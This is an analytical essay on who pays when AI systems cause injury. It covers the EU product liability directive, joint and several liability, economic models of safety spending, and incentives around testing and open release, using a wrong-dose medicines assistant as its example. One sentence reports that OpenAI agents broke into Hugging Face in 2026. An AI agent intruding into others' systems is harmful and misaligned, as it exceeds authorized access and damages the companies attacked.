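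Sometimes disclosure is not enough because the technology is too complex. If the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect, a causal link or both, and shows that what they are trying to prove is likely, the court must presume it. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works to show these difficulties. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

This helps most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. American plaintiffs usually have to prove only that something is more likely than not, which may not be much harder, and they already have broad rights to obtain evidence from the other side. The presumption against a firm that withholds its records is probably the bigger advantage for a European patient.

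None of these rules establishes which firm caused the error. A patient might show that the assistant was probably defective but not that the model was. Asking the model the same question directly, outside the assistant, could supply that evidence. If the developer then refused to hand over its own tests, the court would presume that the model was defective.

Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or looser than its own.

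### Who pays in the end

Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. The court can reduce the award for the patient's own fault but not for the conduct of a third party. If the product in version (d) was defective, a pharmacist's failure to catch the wrong dose would therefore not reduce what the developer or deployer owed the patient.

In the earlier $10 million example, where the deployer has only $1 million, the patient would collect $9 million under the directive, compared with $4 million in an American state with several liability. European awards for pain and suffering depend on national law, so the same injury might bring a smaller award there. But neither a contract nor a national cap can limit a defendant's liability to the patient.

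The firm that paid can seek reimbursement from the other under national law. Small software suppliers, roughly those with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, can agree with the maker of the finished product that it will not seek reimbursement from them. For example, a startup with 20 employees might sell a tuned model to a large medical software company on those terms. If the patient collected full damages from the large company, the company could not recover any of the money from the startup. The patient could still sue the startup directly.

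The supplier's size is measured when it puts the component on the market, counting linked companies. Most foundation model developers will be too big to qualify for the waiver. It is uncertain whether a large developer could achieve much the same result by capping its contractual liability to the deployer at 12 months' fees. The directive expressly permits a waiver of reimbursement only for small suppliers, which suggests that others should not get one, but it otherwise leaves reimbursement to national law.

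### The fine-tuned assistants under the directive

In version (b), the deployer supplied the training examples and the developer tuned the model on its own servers. The deployer is liable as the assistant's manufacturer. The tuned model is a component, and if it gives dangerous doses, the patient has a good argument that it is defective. The developer made the modification itself, so it cannot argue that the defect arose after the model left its control.

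The developer's best defence is that the error came from the deployer's instructions. This defence, like the American one for parts built to a customer's specification, should fail if the base model makes the same error. The directive does not specify what happens when the examples made an existing weakness worse. The developer has the burden of proof, so it may lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

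An American patient in version (b) would have to persuade the court that a hosted model is a product, or prove negligence. The patient might also need to identify a safer design. The European patient avoids those disputes and can collect the full award from a solvent developer, but only if the model itself was defective.

In version (c), the deployer downloaded the weights and tuned them on its own machines, and it is again liable for the whole assistant. The developer's liability depends first on whether it published the model as part of a commercial activity, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside one. A university that releases a model for research would normally fall outside the directive, but a deployer that builds that model into a product is liable for the model's defects.

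A free model can still be commercial. A company might publish weights to win customers for its paid hosting, or supply the model in exchange for personal data. Januschewsky, an Austrian who builds his own software, thinks even a free tool on a company's website would fall under the directive, though he isn't certain. The recitals also describe open-source software as software users can freely use, modify and redistribute. A model whose licence restricts those freedoms may not qualify as open source, even if anyone can download it.

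If the directive applies, the developer would try to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it published the model. Its best evidence would be a comparison of the model's error rates before and after fine-tuning.

The wording on control complicates this defence for developers who release models under open licences. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence expressly permits modification. Read literally, this could make the developer liable for defects that others introduce through substantial modifications. A court would probably look for consent to the particular change, since the developer cannot supervise or correct a copy it doesn't know about, but the text does not clearly require that. New York's substantial modification rule would protect the developer more reliably.

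If the developer is exempt and the deployer has only $1 million, the European patient collects only that amount under the directive. The patient could still sue the developer under national negligence law, but the directive would not help them obtain evidence or prove their claim.

### The withdrawn AI liability directive

A second directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 alongside the product liability reform, would have helped with that kind of claim. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

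Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose maker has to pay for the damage. She wants a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

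Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. This is a reasonable argument against new safety duties, but the AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation. Her side could make a stronger case by citing the product liability directive, which already covers the charger and would cover a patient injured by a defective commercial assistant.

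The remaining gaps mostly involve other kinds of victims and losses. The directive compensates only individuals, and it excludes discrimination, purely financial loss and damage to property used only for business. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A European company in the same position would have no claim under the directive. It would have to rely on a contract or on national law, which might require it to prove that the developer was careless.

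## What each rule does to spending on safety

Tort law can make a firm pay for injuries after they happen, and the prospect of paying affects how much the firm spends on preventing them. Economists usually judge a liability rule by adding the cost of precautions to the expected harm that remains (the loss multiplied by its probability). The best rule has the lowest total, a goal Guido Calabresi set out in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). By this measure, a firm can spend too much on safety as well as too little. The total doesn't depend on who bears the loss, so a rule can do well on this measure and still leave the injured person with no compensation.

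The "cheapest cost avoider" test, which Sharkey and Fischer both use, also comes from Calabresi's work. It identifies a single party, but sometimes two firms should each take precautions. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) is an early economic analysis of injuries caused by more than one wrongdoer.

### A precaution for each firm

Suppose the medicines assistant has a 10% chance of causing the $10 million injury if nobody takes precautions, so the expected harm is $1 million. The developer can test and retrain the model on doses for $200,000, which lowers the chance by 5 percentage points. The deployer can check each answer against a table of safe doses for $150,000, which lowers the chance by 2 percentage points.

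| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of injury | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Deployer | $150,000 | 8% | $800,000 | $950,000 |
| Developer | $200,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Both | $350,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $650,000 |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, but the total cost is lowest when both firms take precautions. Whether they do depends on the liability rule. The analysis assumes for now that both firms can pay any damages, that every valid claim succeeds, and that neither firm can pay the other to take precautions.

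If only the deployer is strictly liable, it adds the dosing check, because the check costs $150,000 and saves it $200,000 in expected damages. The developer never pays for an injury, so it does nothing. The total is $950,000, only slightly lower than with no liability.

If strict liability falls on the developer alone, it spends $200,000 to save $500,000. The deployer does nothing, and the total is $700,000.

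Splitting liability equally between the firms gives the same result. Each firm pays the whole cost of its own precaution but gets only half of the benefit. The developer still takes care, since its half of the saving is $250,000. The deployer would save only $100,000 by spending $150,000, so it skips the check.

Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, find a similar weakness in a model of two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. Each extra load does more damage than the one before, but the firm that adds it pays only a share of the total, so part of the increase falls on the other firm. Both dump too much, even if both can pay. The paper mentions Miceli and Segerson's solution, which is to make each firm pay for all the extra damage it causes. Ordinary compensation can't achieve this because the two payments would add up to more than the victim lost.

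Negligence works better if the court knows that reasonable care requires both precautions. If the developer is careful and the deployer skips the dosing check, the deployer's expected damages are $500,000, or $200,000 if the court excludes injuries that the check would not have prevented. Both figures exceed the cost of the check. The developer has an even stronger reason to take care, so both firms act and the total cost is $650,000. The patient bears the remaining $300,000 of expected harm because neither firm was careless.

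In the landfill model, negligence works this well only with joint and several liability. Under several liability, a careless firm pays only part of the extra damage, and nobody pays the careful firm's share. That result depends on dividing damages by each firm's amount of waste. A jury that divides them by fault should assign a careful developer no share, so a careless deployer would pay everything. If juries often blamed careful developers anyway, careless deployers would again pay only part of the damage.

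### When the firms can bargain

The developer and deployer already have a contract, so they could pay each other for precautions. When only the deployer is liable, the developer's testing is worth $500,000 to the deployer and costs the developer $200,000, so any price in between benefits both. At $300,000, the deployer's total cost falls from $950,000 to $750,000 and the developer makes $100,000.

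When the developer alone is liable, it can pay the deployer between $150,000 and $200,000 to add the dosing check. When each bears half, the developer can contribute between $50,000 and $100,000 towards it. In all these cases both firms take care, and the total falls to $650,000. If bargaining cost nothing and both firms could pay for all the harm, the choice of liability rule would affect their profits but not the patient's safety.

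In practice, though, bargaining costs money. The deal over the dosing check produces a gain of only $50,000 when the developer is liable, so $60,000 of legal fees and inspections would rule it out. The deal over the developer's testing produces a gain of $300,000 when the deployer is liable, so it could still be worthwhile at higher costs, but much more is lost if it fails.

Bargaining between deployers and developers over safety tests may well fail. A deployer that clicks to accept standard terms doesn't negotiate over tests, and it would need some way to verify that the developer had run them. If a thousand deployers use the same model, each can wait for another to pay for the tests. Mansfield argues that manufacturers, unlike consumers, can easily buy safety information separately from a component. That is plausible for a large medical software company, but much less so for a start-up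 that buys access to a model from one of a few developers.

The developer's precaution is also more valuable than the example suggests, because one round of testing could reduce the risk in all thousand deployers' products, while each deployer's dosing check protects only its own patients.

### When the deployer has only $1 million

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that cannot fully pay the damages they owe. An injury of $10 million costs a deployer with $1 million and no insurance no more than an injury of $1 million would.

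If this deployer alone is liable, the dosing check saves it only $20,000 in expected damages, so it won't spend $150,000 on the check. It would need to have $7.5 million at stake for the check to be worth buying. It won't pay for the developer's testing either, because that would save it $50,000 and cost at least $200,000. Neither firm takes care, and the total returns to $1 million. Bargaining doesn't help, because most of the loss falls on a patient who isn't part of the bargain.

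If the developer alone is liable, the deployer's lack of money makes no difference. The developer takes care and pays for the dosing check.

If each firm bears half of the liability and owes only its own share, the developer still tests the model. But the dosing check now saves the developer $100,000 and the deployer $20,000, which together is less than the check costs. Under joint and several liability, the developer would pay $9 million of the $10 million, so the check would save the developer $180,000 and the deployer $20,000, and the firms would agree to add it. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* says one reason for the rule is that one wrongdoer may serve as another's insurer. In this example, the developer insures the deployer, which also gives the developer a reason to pay for the deployer's precautions.

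Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing and has no reason to pay for the check. The deployer skips it because its expected damages are at most $50,000. A court could improve on this by ruling that reasonable care requires a developer to vet its customers' safeguards.

| Rule | Total without bargaining | Total with free bargaining | Total with free bargaining and a $1 million deployer |
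|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability on the deployer | $950,000 | $650,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Strict liability on the developer | $700,000 | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Strict liability, half each, several | $700,000 | $650,000 | $700,000 |
| Strict liability, half each, joint and several | $700,000 | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Negligence | $650,000 | $650,000 | $700,000 |

Joint and several liability can also lead a firm to take less care than it would if it owed only its own share. Suppose one of the firms at the landfill has no money, so the other must pay for all the damage. Kornhauser and Revesz show that a rich firm responds by dumping less, but a firm with moderate assets may decide that an accident would bankrupt it whatever it does, and dump as if it had nothing to lose. They call this a "domino" effect. A $10 million injury would not bankrupt the largest developers, but it might bankrupt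 a small one.

Legislators could instead require deployers to hold enough assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve care but may also keep out firms with few assets. Insurance helps most when the insurer can observe the precautions. If the deployer alone is liable and the developer does nothing, an insurer would need to charge about $1 million to break even, or $800,000 if the deployer adds the dosing check. The lower premium gives the deployer a reason to add it. An insurer that couldn't verify the check would charge the same either way, and the deployer would have no financial reason to take care.

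### Harm that would bankrupt the developer

Negligence gives a firm with limited assets somewhat more reason to take care than strict liability does, because care can free it from liability altogether. If the developer is careful, a deployer would add the dosing check under negligence if it had more than $3 million at stake, but under strict liability it would need more than $7.5 million at stake. This advantage disappears if the court can identify and exclude the injuries that the check would not have prevented.

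Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about developers. He imagines one with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Its choices are:

- a basic safety programme, which costs $10 million and lowers the risk from 2% to 1%
- an advanced programme, which costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%
- a comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%.

The comprehensive programme is the best for society. Its cost and the remaining expected harm total $400 million, compared with about $2 billion for the basic one. But under strict liability, a developer that can lose at most $5 billion would choose the basic programme, because it would cost the developer $60 million including expected damages, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

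Under negligence, the developer would choose the advanced programme if that would satisfy a court, since it would then spend $50 million and owe no damages. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives it a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. On his figures, that incentive is too weak, because if a court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to buy the basic one for $10 million and accept expected damages of $50 million.

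Companies don't decide purely by such calculations. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's lawyers can at least argue that better precautions might save it from liability. But he accepts that no liability rule gives adequate incentives when the harm is this large. A developer already facing a ruinous claim might even take more risks, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Duties on deployers alone

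In the medicines example, making only the deployer liable improves safety slightly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a duty on deployers alone could instead reduce safety. The paper analyzes minimum safety standards rather than damages. A developer first chooses how safe to make a general-purpose model, and a deployer then adds safety while adapting it. The firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product, so both invest in safety even without regulation.

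Let *x* be the safety of the developer's model and *y* the safety of the finished product. If the firms split the revenue equally and the other parameters equal 1, the developer earns *y*/2 − *x*² and the deployer earns *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)². The squared terms are the costs, so doubling the safety a firm adds quadruples its cost. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 and earns 0.1875, and the product's safety is 0.50.

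Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to ensure a safety level of at least 0.49, which is below the product's current level. The developer can now invest nothing, knowing that the deployer must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the deployer's falls to about 0.005, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. Without the standard, the developer could not have done this profitably, because the deployer would have added only 0.25 and revenue would have dropped.

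The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but under the same equations other standards cause larger falls. If the firms split revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and a standard of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every division of revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak standard on deployers reduces safety. The range of harmful standards is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue.

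A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety, but it can burden the deployer. If the regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 1.0, the product meets that standard, but the developer contributes only about 0.29 and the deployer makes no profit.

Standards for both firms can work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1.0, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The standards make the deployer's promise to do its share credible. Without them, once the developer had invested, the deployer would earn more by adding less than it had promised.

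Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which firms invest in performance as well as safety. Weak standards aimed mainly at the deployer could again make the product less safe. In a separate example with three deployers, a standard that applied only to deployers made two of the three products less safe.

These results assume that customers pay more for safety, that the developer can predict the deployer's response, and that both firms comply with the standards. In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether legislators should choose liability, audits or taxes. He compares a rule that covers only deployers to one that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their large suppliers.

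The closest equivalent in tort law would be an undemanding negligence standard that applied only to deployers. Under strict liability, by contrast, a solvent deployer still pays for the harm that remains, so it may have reason to do more than the minimum. The developer in the medicines example takes no care without liability, so it has nothing to cut back. But real developers already test their models, partly for commercial reasons, so the warning from Laufer and colleagues is worth taking seriously, though it is unknown how much developers would cut back.

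### Why a developer might not look for risks

The discussion so far has assumed that both firms know the risks, but someone has to discover them. A company that tests its product may create evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew. Knowledge of a danger can expose a company to punitive damages as well as compensation. Ramakrishnan argues that liability can therefore discourage developers from testing their models, investigating what they find and disclosing it. This problem is familiar from lawsuits over toxic substances, but he considers it more serious for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Colorado's statutory exclusion for suppliers without actual knowledge may create a similar incentive.

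Testing can also help a defendant. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide, alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week. OpenAI replied that the model had passed thorough testing, including tests of its effects on users' mental health. A developer that had run no tests could not give that answer, though one whose tests had revealed a danger might have preferred not to run them.

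Under strict liability, the developer would pay whether or not it knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan thinks this would only partly solve the problem, because evidence of knowledge would still increase punitive damages and perhaps awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that a model caused an injury would also put the developer at greater legal risk, because the victim would no longer have to prove carelessness.

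Developers also spend less on precautions when injured people have weak evidence. In the medicines example, the developer saves $500,000 in damages by testing only if it expects to pay for every injury that testing would have prevented. If patients could prove only one case in four, the developer would save $125,000 by spending $200,000 on testing, so it would not test. Awards of four times the harm would restore the full incentive, provided the developer could pay them.

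The main reply to Ramakrishnan's argument is that the law can require developers to investigate. If a court treats a developer that skipped an obvious dosing test as though it had seen the result, the developer gains much less from not knowing. Rane makes a similar proposal in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, arguing that those best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to do so. Under this proposal, responsibility would depend on how diligently each party investigated and acted on what it knew. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people, but a developer could rebut this with published analyses of its model's behaviour and independent tests that cover the ways people actually use it.

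Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could order extra damages when a developer has wrongfully injured someone and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had failed to hire evaluators could be personally liable.

Ramakrishnan doubts, with good reason, that these penalties would be enough. They apply only after a victim wins a lawsuit, and a developer that never looked for the problem has made winning harder. Extra damages also do little to deter a company already facing bankruptcy. He therefore wants laws that require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt and give independent experts or officials the power to check their work. For an ordinary risk such as wrong doses, where everyone knows which test to run, a court-enforced duty to investigate could still be very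 effective.

### Open release

Liability could push a developer towards or away from publishing its model's weights. When an attacker uses a model through an API, the developer's logs may help victims prove which model was involved, but after an attack with a downloaded model, they may have no such evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer worried about lawsuits could therefore have a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier form of release. Negligence partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can find that the decision to publish was careless.

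A developer that gives its model away can't raise the price to cover damages. Suppose publication is worth $400,000 to the developer and $1 million to outside researchers and businesses. Testing costs the developer $200,000 and leaves $500,000 in expected harm, so publication is worthwhile overall. Under strict liability, the developer would bear the full $700,000 for a benefit of $400,000, so it would keep the model private. Under negligence, it would pay only for the testing and would publish.

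Negligence can also lead to too many releases. If outsiders gained only $100,000, the total benefit would be $500,000 and publication would do more harm than good, but a careful developer would still publish. Gabriel Weil makes a similar argument for strict liability. In his view, negligence liability depends on whether a company took adequate precautions, not on whether it should have undertaken a dangerous activity at all.

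Ramakrishnan replies that courts do ask the broader question. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of an extremely dangerous model the same way. A closer case would be much harder, because the court would have to estimate benefits spread across thousands of unknown users. Ramakrishnan adds that as dangerous capabilities become common, publishing a model may sometimes help defenders more than attackers, though he regards this as an open question.

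### Competition between developers and between deployers

Rules that make developers cover damages that insolvent deployers can't pay could make it harder for small firms to get access to models. Suppose the developer has tested its model, the deployer has no dosing check, and each bears half of the liability under a joint and several rule. The developer's expected damages are $250,000 if the deployer can pay its half, and $450,000 if the deployer has only $1 million. A developer would have reason to charge the smaller firm $200,000 more, demand that it buy insurance, or turn it away.

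The higher price is partly good for safety, because it reflects a cost that the patient would otherwise bear. But a firm's assets are a poor guide to how careful it is. A start-up with an excellent dosing check could pay more than a careless large company, unless the developer inspected both products.

Developers could avoid the problem by building more applications themselves, as Goldman fears they will. A single firm that trained the model and sold the medicines assistant would bear the whole $10 million and could choose both precautions, so it would reach the lowest total cost without bargaining. Patients might be safer, but they would have fewer companies to choose from, and the developer might know less about medicines than a specialist.

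Placing liability on deployers doesn't guarantee competition either. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, standards that apply only to deployers often shift profit to the developer, and a strict standard can leave the deployer with no profit. Liability for developers may also keep out new developers that can't afford insurance or a long legal defence. None of these models shows which effect would be largest.

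### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have measured how liability rules affect AI companies' spending on safety. The totals in the medicines example follow from its invented numbers, and the backfiring effect follows from Laufer and colleagues' equations. Ramakrishnan's argument about disclosure draws on experience with other dangerous products, not on measurements of what AI developers do.

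The closest evidence on innovation comes from medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sharp increase in liability risk for American suppliers of polymers for implants, the industry in which DuPont stopped selling to Vitek. They compared changes in affected and unaffected technologies. Innovation fell substantially in implants, which the suppliers' customers made, but the increase in risk had no significant effect on patents for the polymers.

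Something similar could happen if developers stopped supplying deployers in risky fields. DuPont earned almost nothing from Vitek, whereas selling access to deployers is a major business for AI developers, so they are unlikely to abandon it altogether. But they might well stop serving a small group of customers whose products attract many lawsuits, such as makers of medical apps.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) studied how lawsuits affected leading medical device firms. They found that both the defendants and other firms making the same category of device became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms' patenting did not slow. Counting products cannot show whether the decline meant that patients lost useful treatments, that companies held back dangerous ones, or some of each.

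Ramakrishnan cites research in which the threat of reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than the damages did. If the same is true of AI developers, a public trial could affect their spending on safety even when a contract makes the deployer pay the whole award.
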